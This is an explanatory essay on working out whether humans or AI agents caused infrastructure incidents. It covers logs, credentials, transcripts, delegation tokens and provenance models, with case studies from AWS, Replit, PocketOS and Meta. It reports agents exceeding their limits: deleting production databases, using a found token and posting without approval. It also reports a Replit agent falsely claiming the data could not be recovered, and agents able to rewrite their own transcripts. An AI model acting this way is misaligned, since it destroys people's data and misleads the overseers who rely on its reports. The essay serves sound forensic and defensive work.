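# Attributing blame between humans and AI agents after infrastructure incidents

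## What attribution means and how it goes wrong

In investigations of computer incidents, attribution means establishing who or what carried out an action, and on whose behalf. Investigators have long done this for break-ins by outsiders and mistakes by staff. It has become harder since organisations began letting AI agents run commands on the servers, databases and networks their engineers manage, often under the engineers' own accounts. When something breaks, people may disagree about whether a person or an agent caused it, and the records may fit either explanation.

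### How an agent acts on a server

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can act on real systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides each pass through the loop into planning a step, acting, and observing the outcome.

The model only produces text. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free some disk space. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that names a tool (the command line, say) and the command to run. Nothing has happened to the server yet. A separate program, the harness, checks the tool call against whatever permissions the engineer has set, runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which then writes its next request. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "harness" has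 no single agreed definition, but writers on the subject mostly agree that the model supplies the reasoning while the harness supplies the tools and the limits on their use.

A server accepts commands only from a requester that presents a credential, which is a password, a key or an access token (a string of characters that works for whoever holds it). Many agents use the credentials of the person who started them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three widely used coding agents and found that, by default, whatever the model writes runs with that user's full authority.

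Each part of this chain leaves a record. The company that hosts the model can see which customer account sent it requests. The harness saves the agent's messages, tool calls and results in a transcript, which *Inference after coding agents* (2026) calls a trace or log. The service that issues credentials may log each one it grants. The target system, which is the server or cloud service that carries out the command, keeps its own log. A typical example is CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud business AWS. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, an entry contains the action and its parameters, the network address the request came from, the client software, the identity behind the request, and a time taken from the clock of the AWS machine that handled it.

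Some of these records are easier to change than others. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code stores transcripts as unencrypted text files on the user's computer, protected only by file permissions. Claude Code deletes most of them after 30 days by default, and a user can delete them sooner with one command. A CloudTrail entry, by contrast, originates on Amazon's machines. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, states the general rule that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. We can therefore call a record independent if neither the suspected person nor the suspected agent could write to or alter it. The target's log usually qualifies, but not if a suspect administers the storage where the company keeps its copy.

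### An invented incident

In a hypothetical incident, a request bearing an engineer's access token deletes the storage volume that holds a company's production database at 02:14. The engineer has an agent session open on their workstation at the time, but the agent's closing summary doesn't mention a deletion. The engineer blames the agent. A second administrator had access to both the workstation and the database server, and so could also have used the token.

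The details are made up, but Reid and colleagues mention a similar real event in which a coding agent deleted a live production database.

Suppose the company's log resembles CloudTrail. The simplest sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* identifies the requester by a user name, "Alice", an account number and a few other identifiers. A similar entry for 02:14 would contain the engineer's name. It might also contain the workstation's network address and list the client software as the standard AWS command-line program, which the engineer, the agent and the administrator can all use. Every field would be accurate, but the entry wouldn't show whether the engineer typed the command, the agent issued it, or the administrator logged in to the workstation remotely and ran it there.

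### Issuer, cause and answerability

"Who did it?" combines three questions: which actor's keystroke or tool call produced the request, what led to that action, and who should answer for it.

The engineer, the agent or the administrator issued the command that deleted the volume, and good enough logs would show which. The causes of the deletion can extend beyond whoever issued the command. If it was the agent, the engineer may have told it to clear out unused volumes. The model may have mistaken the production volume for a test copy. An outsider may have planted text that looked like an instruction in a web page or file that the agent read. This can work because, as Li and colleagues explain, the model receives the user's request and the contents of a file in the same input and cannot reliably tell them apart. The permissions may also have been too broad, if a token for a routine job allowed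 the destruction of live data. Several of these can be true at once.

Logs alone cannot settle who should answer for an incident, because that depends partly on who had which duties. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot suffer a sanction or answer for what it does, so the search has to end at a person or an organisation. They distinguish causal attribution (which agent caused an outcome) from principal attribution (which person or organisation, called the principal, authorised the agent to act). The distinction is useful, but their causal attribution covers both the issuing of an action and what led up to it, which can point to different actors. Identifying the principal does not settle who should answer either, since an engineer may have authorised an agent in good faith under a company policy that should not have been written. Zhao holds that even complete records cannot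 establish a person's intent or legal responsibility.

In a small case from mid-2025, the answers were three different parties. In the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. While some of them were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the contacts, although people kept telling them there was no list. In the account by Reid and colleagues, Claude Sonnet issued the action that made the file, and o3's invention led to it. If anyone should answer for the wasted time, it is presumably AI Digest, which ran the experiment and let files circulate without labels showing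 where they came from.

The evidence needed for attribution can be split between organizations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation that had produced the attack. The paper argues that, in general, the operator of a service under attack can see actions, accounts and network traffic, but none of these identifies the model's vendor, the session or the customer behind the attack.

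### Four ways to reach the wrong answer

Attribution can fail because of malice or a faulty report, or even when nobody misleads anyone. In each case, it helps to ask which records someone would have to write to or erase for the wrong answer to pass a check.

**A person frames an agent.** Framing means making evidence point to an actor who did not commit the act. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Germany's federal cybersecurity office, warns that the people who oversee AI systems, and those who work beside them, can be malicious. The easiest way to frame an agent requires no forgery. If a person and an agent share a token, the person can run a command and blame the agent, and the target's log will be consistent with the false claim.

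A false claim that an agent took some action becomes less credible once somebody opens the transcript and finds no matching tool call. To hide the mismatch, the person making the claim must be able to alter or delete the transcript, which is rarely hard on their own workstation. When Li and colleagues placed a forged record in a saved session, all three coding agents loaded it on resuming as though the user had written it, without checking where it had come from.

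In a subtler version, the person tells the agent to delete the volume and then removes the instruction from the transcript. The agent did issue the command, so the target's log matches the surviving tool call, and only the account of what led to it is false. A copy of the conversation stored out of the person's reach might expose this, but no log on the target would. In the 02:14 incident, the second administrator could do any of this as easily as the engineer, and could make the evidence implicate either the engineer or the agent.

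**An agent misreports its actions.** A self-report is what an agent says it did, either in a closing summary or in reply to a question. An agent needs no special access to give a false one, because it writes the report itself. The report can be false without any intent to deceive. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and losing track of long tasks among the common faults of language models. If the agent deleted the volume at 02:14 and its summary leaves that out, anyone who compares the summary with the transcript will find the tool call.

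An agent's false account can survive comparison with its transcript only if the agent can change the transcript too. Li and colleagues tested three agents, and two could rewrite their transcripts when running without permission checks. The third failed only because an unrelated filter blocked it. These results show that the transcripts were unprotected, but not that agents alter them of their own accord. To survive comparison with the target's log, the agent would also need write access to that log, which its credential normally wouldn't give it unless it was using a log administrator's token.

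**An agent's action is attributed to the person whose credential it used.** The target system correctly records the credential, so the entry can mislead without anyone tampering with the log. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) asserts that an agent's action under a person's credential looks the same as that person's own action in every downstream log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says "often", which is more accurate. It proposes giving an agent a credential with two identifiers, one for the person and one for the agent, so that the log can show both who authorised an action and which agent performed it.

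Some services have begun to distinguish agents' actions from humans' in their logs. AWS now marks requests that come through the agent servers it runs, and for calls to its main agent server it also logs a session identifier and a copy of the request's parameters, according to its documentation. GitHub, the code-hosting service, has an audit-log field for whether the actor is an AI agent and another that links to the agent's session, according to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026). These marks depend on the route a request takes. If an agent runs ordinary AWS commands on a workstation with the engineer's token, its requests bypass AWS's agent servers and arrive unmarked. An unmarked request at 02:14 would therefore be poor evidence that a human typed the command.

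**Honest confusion from poor records.** Often the records have expired or do not line up, and nobody is misleading anyone. *Where Accountability Lives* found that GitHub keeps the record of who approved a change for 180 days, and one class of events for only seven. AWS warns that tool names in its logs may differ from those in the agent's client, and that the log files are in no particular order. Records also use different clocks. The transcripts that Li and colleagues examined used the clock of the machine the agent ran on, whereas CloudTrail uses Amazon's. If the engineer's workstation ran three minutes slow, a tool call that deleted the volume at 02:14 would appear in the transcript at 02:11, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a different command.

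In a teaching example by Zhao, an agent sends an email that required a person's prior approval. The agent's record of the email lacks the identifier needed to match it with other logs, and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the audit has to name the missing record. This seems right, partly because innocent loss can be hard to tell from deliberate destruction. If an engineer deletes a transcript on day 29, an investigator finds much the same gap as if the harness had deleted it on schedule a day or two later.

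### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools appear in most proposals for better records. One is the cryptographic hash, a short string that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing a file's current hash with the original therefore shows whether the file has changed, provided the original hash is stored where a forger cannot alter it.

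A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the private key with the message's hash to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. Signatures support non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny the message later. However, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, notes that a signature attributes a message only to the holder of the signing key. If the deletion request at 02:14 carried a valid signature from a key on the engineer's workstation, that would show which key produced it but not who used the key, because the engineer, the agent and the second administrator could all have done so.

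## Surveys and incident reports from working systems

Shared credentials cause confusion only where organisations let agents use them. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online about this practice in January 2026 and published the results in March.

### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

CSA asked what kind of identity an agent typically acts under, and respondents could choose more than one answer. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 52% chose an application or workload identity, an account that belongs to a piece of software. Respondents also chose shared or generic service accounts (43%), a dedicated identity for the agent (36%), and a human user's identity (31%), while 12% were unsure.

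When an agent acts under a dedicated identity, the target system's log records the agent's name. If it uses a workload identity, the log points to a program, though other software may run under the same identity. An action logged under a shared account could have come from any person or program that has the password. When the agent uses a human user's identity, the log entry has the same ambiguity as the 02:14 entry.

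The best-known figure from the survey is 68%. It covers everyone except the 32% who said they could tell agents' actions from humans' "very clearly", so it would include someone who can usually tell the two apart after some work. The title of the press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), leaves out the important word "very".

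More reassuringly, 69% agreed, though only 25% strongly, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. If all 228 people answered both questions, at least 37% can trace an agent's actions in this sense but cannot very clearly tell them from a human's. These answers are compatible, because a company may know that an engineer started an agent session without knowing whether a particular command came from the agent or the engineer.

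Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. A high figure for confusion helps Aembit sell its product. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who worry about agent identities may have been more likely to answer. If they were, the margin of error for the 68% figure, which would be about six percentage points in a random sample of 228, means little. Some respondents also seem to have read the questions differently from others, since 18% reported that their organisations used no agents, but only 15% reported having none in production.

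Even so, about 70 respondents reported agents acting under a human user's identity, which is enough to show that the practice is real and fairly ordinary, even without a representative sample. The survey can't show what share of all organisations do this. It also can't show how well their staff can read the resulting logs, because CSA asked people what they could do and didn't test them, for instance by having them sort log entries from agents and humans.

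CSA also asked who is responsible when an agent does something unwanted. Of the respondents, 28% named security or IT teams, 25% named development or engineering teams, and 18% named business or product owners. Only 6% named the person who started the agent. Amazon publicly took a position close to that of the 6% after an outage in December 2025.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

The outage hit Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make some changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.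 AWS treated its agents as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company called the event extremely limited and argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

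The two sides also disagree about a second incident, in which Amazon employees said another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part. According to The Decoder, Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if something failed in an internal system, but anyone who read only the later one would probably conclude that nothing had happened.

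Amazon's argument about developer tools is partly right. A role is a set of permissions that a server grants to whoever presents the matching credential. If the role allowed its holder to delete the environment, AWS's servers would have accepted the command from Kiro, an ordinary script or the engineer. A narrower role would have prevented the outage, so the misconfigured role was one of the causes.

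Kiro's choice could also have been a cause. A role can permit a deletion but doesn't issue it, and an engineer with the same permissions might have fixed the original fault without deleting anything. One way to find out would be to compare how often engineers and agents with similar permissions and tasks make destructive changes. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the relevant kind of comparison, but the claim needs figures to support it.

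The role also does not explain why nobody stopped the command. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so either an engineer approved the deletion or somebody had set Kiro to proceed without asking. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer read the plan and approved it. But if Kiro went ahead without asking, the engineer may never have seen the command, and the human error was in the settings. Amazon did not say in its statement which of these happened, but Kiro's transcript should show it.

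Amazon never denied that Kiro issued the deletion, and it more or less conceded that the tool took part when it called Kiro's involvement a coincidence. The claim that Kiro itself chose to delete the environment still rests on unnamed sources.

It is unclear who should be held responsible. "User error" seems to point to the engineer who ran Kiro, but someone else may have set up the role. Amazon's managers also decided how staff would use these tools. Engadget reports that they set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the user-error explanation, but that inference is weak, because a reviewer would catch a person's mistake as readily as an agent's. The new rule does suggest that the lack of a reviewer contributed to the outage, and it would be odd to hold one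 engineer responsible for a gap in company policy.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to blame something else. The motives of the Financial Times's sources are unknown. A month later, Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* stated as fact that Amazon's coding tool had caused at least two AWS outages, and left out Amazon's denial. It also reported that Amazon's leaders had acknowledged in a March meeting that changes made with generative AI were disrupting its online retail business. The acknowledgment makes the company's earlier reassurance about mistakes with AI tools less convincing, though it doesn't directly concern Cost Explorer.

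### Replit and the false statement about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting software. The agent deleted the app's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

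Nobody disputes that the agent issued the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed it and called it unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). His confirmation is strong evidence because Replit ran both the agent and the platform that held the database, so his staff could check, and because the admission embarrassed his own company.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. According to SaaStr, it claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". This was false, and Lemkin restored the data himself. SaaStr's article accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal what it had done. TechTarget quotes a more mundane explanation from Masad, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin could not have told from the false statement alone whether the agent was ignorant or trying to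 conceal something.

Lemkin could have checked Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack found already described the rollback feature and mentioned that it covered database changes. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, because it was wrong. Masad had already confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin presumably meant that the data wasn't permanently lost.

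The parties mostly agree about the causes too. Replit used a single database for both development and live data, and its platform gave the agent direct access to it. SaaStr tentatively accepts some blame for not realising this ("Our fault?"), but adds that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text for the model to read. Replit later separated the development and live databases. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so it remains unclear how he instructed the agent before the deletion.

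Both sides had something to gain from their accounts. Lemkin had been posting about the project for an audience throughout, and Replit wanted to keep its customers' trust. CPO Magazine reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

The deletion at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 closely resembles the invented incident at 02:14. PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms and kept its production database with Railway, a cloud-hosting company. Its founder was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It looked for another credential, found a Railway token in an unrelated file, and sent one request that deleted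 the production volume and its backups in nine seconds, by Crane's count.

Crane had created the token himself to manage the company's web domains. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and explains that Railway's servers carried it out as they would any authenticated request from a command line or an automated build.

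Railway's records could therefore confirm the token, the command and the time, but nothing in the request identified an agent. Abdelwahab still writes that the agent decided on the deletion by itself. He presumably learned this from Crane or from the explanation Crane had the agent write afterwards, so Railway's agreement with Crane adds little independent support. There is no particular reason to doubt Crane, but only Cursor's transcript could rule out that someone at PocketOS ran the command by hand. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's explanation, but not the whole session.

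Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate explanations like this agent's from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. The explanation is therefore weaker evidence than Crane suggests by calling it a confession and treating it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree mainly about the causes. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that each has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that the token in this incident had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He also concedes that deletions through Railway's API, which this request used, happened immediately, while deletions through its web dashboard had a 48-hour delay. Railway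 has since added the delay to API deletions.

Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that his newest usable backup was three months old and that Railway could not say whether it could recover anything more recent. Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies later worked together on Railway's tools. The recovery meant that the harm was smaller than Crane's account suggested, but nobody has revised the account of who issued the command.

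When Crane wrote his post, some of his customers had no booking records and he had contacted a lawyer. He blames Cursor and Railway, and says he stored the token because Railway failed to warn him what the token could do. Railway had been promoting a service that connects agents to its platform, and much of Abdelwahab's post recommends Railway's tools for agents.

### Meta and the advice on the forum

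In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Landymore recounts that another employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and that for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta classed the event as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

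The Information called the agent "rogue" in its headline and, in its opening sentence, blamed the exposure on an action the agent took without approval. Meta replied that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the employee knew from a footer that the reply came from a bot. Meta also said that further checks by the engineer who acted on the reply would have prevented the incident.

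These accounts are compatible because they concern different actions. The agent published the forum post, and a person made the change that exposed the data. Calling the agent rogue suggests that it exposed the data itself, which The Information's reporting doesn't support. Meta's reply doesn't address the missing approval. The causes include the bad advice, its unapproved publication, the employee's decision to follow it and, presumably, whatever allowed one employee to expose so much data. Meta's statement gives a reason to criticise the employee but doesn't explain why that person is more responsible than those who gave the agent posting permissions.

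The employee who made the change presumably used their own credentials. The footer correctly identified who had written the post, as a provenance label should. But it also gave Meta a reason to blame the reader, and Meta had an obvious interest in playing down its agent's part.

### The deleted television series

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, about a month before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary for the news service Omni, stated as fact in its headline that the agent was responsible. In the text, TV4, which was due to broadcast the series, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement.

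TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, soon denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement, since an employee might, for example, have told an agent to delete the wrong folder. Five days after the first report, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edit had failed, so the editors had to start again.

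TV4's finding deserves more weight than the original story, because it followed an investigation and a named executive had publicly given the same explanation. But TV4 was describing a deletion on its supplier's server, and none of these three articles quotes Mastiff. The server's logs would be better evidence than either account. There is also no sign that anyone invented the agent to protect a colleague. The newspaper's sources may have repeated a rumour that sounded plausible in 2026.

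### The rival accounts compared

| Incident | Whose credential | What each party says | What is public | Who had an interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The engineer's permissions, according to the Financial Times's sources | Sources: Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon: user error and a misconfigured role | Amazon's statement and press reports; the postmortem is internal | Amazon sells Kiro; the sources' motives are unknown |
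| Replit, July 2025 | Access that Replit's platform gave the agent | SaaStr: the agent broke a freeze and lied about recovery. Masad: the agent deleted the data and lacked documentation | Posts by Lemkin and Masad and SaaStr's article, but not the full prompts | Lemkin had an audience; Replit sells the agent |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that Crane created for another purpose | Crane: Cursor and Railway failed. Abdelwahab: the token's scope was too broad, and Railway's interface deleted too quickly | The command, the agent's explanation and Railway's reply | Crane had customers to answer to and had contacted a lawyer; Railway was promoting tools for agents |
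| Meta, March 2026 | Presumably the employee's own, for the change that exposed data | The Information: the agent posted without approval. Meta: the agent only answered a question, and a person failed to check | Meta's statements and press reports; the incident report is internal | Meta built the agent |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Unknown | Aftonbladet's sources: an agent deleted the series. TV4: human error, no AI | Statements to the press | TV4 and Mastiff both had reputations to protect |

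In each case, the people best able to read the logs also had an interest in the outcome. Masad's statement is the most believable in the table because he could check the facts and his statement counted against him. Amazon could also check the facts, but its explanation suited its business, so an outsider has more reason to ask for the underlying records.

### Catalogues compiled by researchers

Several research groups now collect such incidents in a standard form. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separately records who acted and how the event became public. It also distinguishes actual harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. The Replit deletion is listed under actual harm as entry AIR-2025-0061.

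*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents: 72 that caused harm in the wild, 89 researchers' demonstrations on commercial products, 28 from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 attack campaigns. Coding agents account for 67 of them. Researchers mostly demonstrated attacks with planted instructions, but the actual harm came mostly from agents' own decisions. In one group of 27 incidents, agents took high-impact actions without the confirmation or limits a human process would require. In some of these, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts, so anyone judging by the account name would have blamed the employees.

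*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different source, 547 confirmed failures reported in GitHub issues. The most serious failures happened during routine tasks, without an attacker. So an investigator who finds that an agent issued a destructive command shouldn't assume that an outsider tricked it.

These catalogues depend on the quality of the original reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified more than 550 incidents and found that reports rarely recorded details consistently enough for a finer classification. Entries can also contain errors. On the Meta incident, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* cites a single press report, but it hedges its claims and mentions that an employee followed the agent's advice. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026)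 omits the employee and describes a rogue agent acting without approval. The entry also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but OpenClaw is an open-source agent, and The Information had only compared Meta's tool to it. Anyone using this summary to count data exposures by agents would include one that a person carried out.

Another problem with using catalogues to study blame is that they mostly start from events that somebody has already connected to an agent, so they cannot measure how often people blame agents wrongly. The Swedish series, for example, would have qualified for a catalogue of agent incidents on 14 October but not on 19 October. Catalogues also miss cases in which an agent acted under an employee's name and nobody noticed.

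## Models of identity, delegation and provenance

Before today's AI agents existed, web engineers had standardised a token that can name both a person and whoever acts for them.

### Impersonation and delegation

Many online services control access through OAuth, a family of standards in which an authorisation server issues tokens that other servers accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another, resulting in either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the program gets a token that identifies only the person, so a server receiving it cannot tell the program from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the person. An agent that picks up an engineer's token from the workstation skips the exchange but leaves the same log entry as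 impersonation.

To get a delegated token, the agent's software sends the authorisation server two existing tokens: a subject token for the engineer and an actor token for the agent. The server checks both and decides, under its own policy, whether to issue a combined one. In the 02:14 incident, its decoded contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
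  "scope": "volumes.read volumes.delete",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-session-7" }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service it is meant for, and what its holder may do. The outer "sub" (subject) is the engineer, and "act" (actor) is the agent session making the request on the engineer's behalf. A real token would also have an expiry time. The authorisation server normally signs the contents, so the agent can't remove its own name without invalidating the signature. If the server had left out the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token.

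If session 7 hands part of the job to a second agent, the server can nest one "act" inside another, with the current actor outermost. Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as information only, and forbid the target to consider them when it decides whether to allow a request. The standard has no common rules for preserving or validating such a chain from one exchange to the next, so Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose some in a draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. McGuinness (2026) notes in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards don't classify actors by type. In one of the RFC's examples the actor is "admin@example.com", presumably a person, so an "act" line doesn't by itself show that an AI was involved.

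The token also leaves out the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, observes that a permission such as "files.read" doesn't express why a person granted it. The example token would let session 7 delete any volume the engineer could delete, even if the engineer had only asked it to free some disk space.

Delegation helps only while the agent has no access to the engineer's ordinary token. If session 7 found that token, as the agent at PocketOS found one, its request would have no "act" line.

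### The W3C provenance model

A token covers one request. An investigator also needs to connect that request to the files, commands and people around it, which is the purpose of a provenance record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted a general model called PROV for such records. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, build it from three kinds of thing:

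- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a storage volume or a prompt.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as running a command.
- An agent is anything that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People and organisations count, as does running software.

Since PROV's "agent" is so much broader than an AI agent, "party" is a less confusing word for it.

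Named relations connect entities, activities and parties into a graph. "Was generated by" links an entity to the activity that produced it, and "used" links an activity to an entity it drew on. "Was associated with" links an activity to a party that had a role in it, and "acted on behalf of" links a party to whoever delegated the work. Recording a deletion also requires "was invalidated by", which links an entity to the activity that ended its existence.

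An association between a party and an activity doesn't identify who issued a command unless the record also specifies that role. Several parties can be associated with one activity, and in one of Moreau and Missier's examples they are the logged-in user and the designer of the workflow. In an example of delegation, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but by design, the model doesn't specify who bears responsibility or how much.

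A path through the provenance graph doesn't establish a cause. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from the paint. Similarly, an agent might read a web page containing a planted instruction and then delete a volume for an unrelated reason.

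PROV can also record where a provenance record came from, by grouping statements into a named bundle and attributing the bundle to its author. An investigator could keep the statements from the engineer's harness in one bundle and those from the storage service in another, which is useful when the two disagree. However, an author can still put false statements in a correctly attributed bundle.

### Prompts and model calls

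PROV has a category for software but none for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds both. It treats an AI agent as a type of party, and each tool execution or model call as an activity. Prompts and responses are entities, stored with the model's name and settings. A "was informed by" link connects a tool execution to the model call it depended on.

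Souza and colleagues' test case is a planned system for controlling a metal 3D printer. For each layer, a physics simulation explores several settings, another program scores the results, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the print. With the graph, an operator can trace a bad choice back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor readings, or forward to the layers it affected. Souza and colleagues demonstrated such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

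To capture all this, a programmer adds a one-line marker to the code of each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper, which saves the prompts and responses. This works well for finding faults when a system's operators all want the answer. However, the graph would omit a command typed in another terminal or a tool that nobody had marked, and those gaps matter in a dispute. One of the example queries also retrieves the "reasoning behind the decision" by reading the model's response. The graph can show that the model gave this explanation of its own decision, but not that the explanation is correct.

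*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an agent's action from what justified it. For instance, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The survey also proposes labelling records with how they were produced and how well they are protected from change. Few of the reviewed systems reported any protection that would reveal tampering, but the survey covers a curated selection, so it can't show how common such protection is.

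*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents. It likewise states that the system's links record structure and do not show why a model acted. It contrasts these links with AttriGuard, which replays an agent's run under altered conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted text. Such a replay tests the cause more directly than a graph does, but the result is still an inference because a model may respond differently each time.

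### The 02:14 deletion as a graph

The table sets out the 02:14 incident in PROV's terms, first with the engineer's shared token and then with the delegated token shown above.

| Relation | Shared token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| The production volume "was invalidated by" | The deletion at 02:14 | The deletion at 02:14 |
| The log entry "was generated by" | The deletion at 02:14 | The deletion at 02:14 |
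| The deletion "used" | The engineer's token | A token identifying the engineer and session 7 |
| The deletion "was associated with" | An unknown party using the engineer's account | Agent session 7 |
| "Acted on behalf of" | No link, because the issuer is unknown | Session 7 acted on behalf of the engineer |

With the shared token, the graph can show what happened, when, and with whose permissions, but not who issued the command. PROV allows an association with the party left blank, meaning that someone was involved but the record doesn't specify who, and this graph should use one. Software that converts logs into PROV automatically might well fill the blank with the engineer's name, producing a record that is valid PROV but possibly false.

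The delegated version shows that session 7 issued the command, using authority that came from the engineer. Neither version shows what led to the deletion. For that, the investigator would need the additions from PROV-AGENT. These might link the tool call to a model call whose prompt included both the engineer's request to clear out unused volumes and a tool result that wrongly listed the production volume as unused. In that case, the wrong listing would be a plausible cause.

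Neither version settles who should answer for the deletion, although the delegation link identifies a person whose duties are worth examining. Neither version records the second administrator, so no query will find that person even if they sent the command.

### A definition of agent non-repudiation

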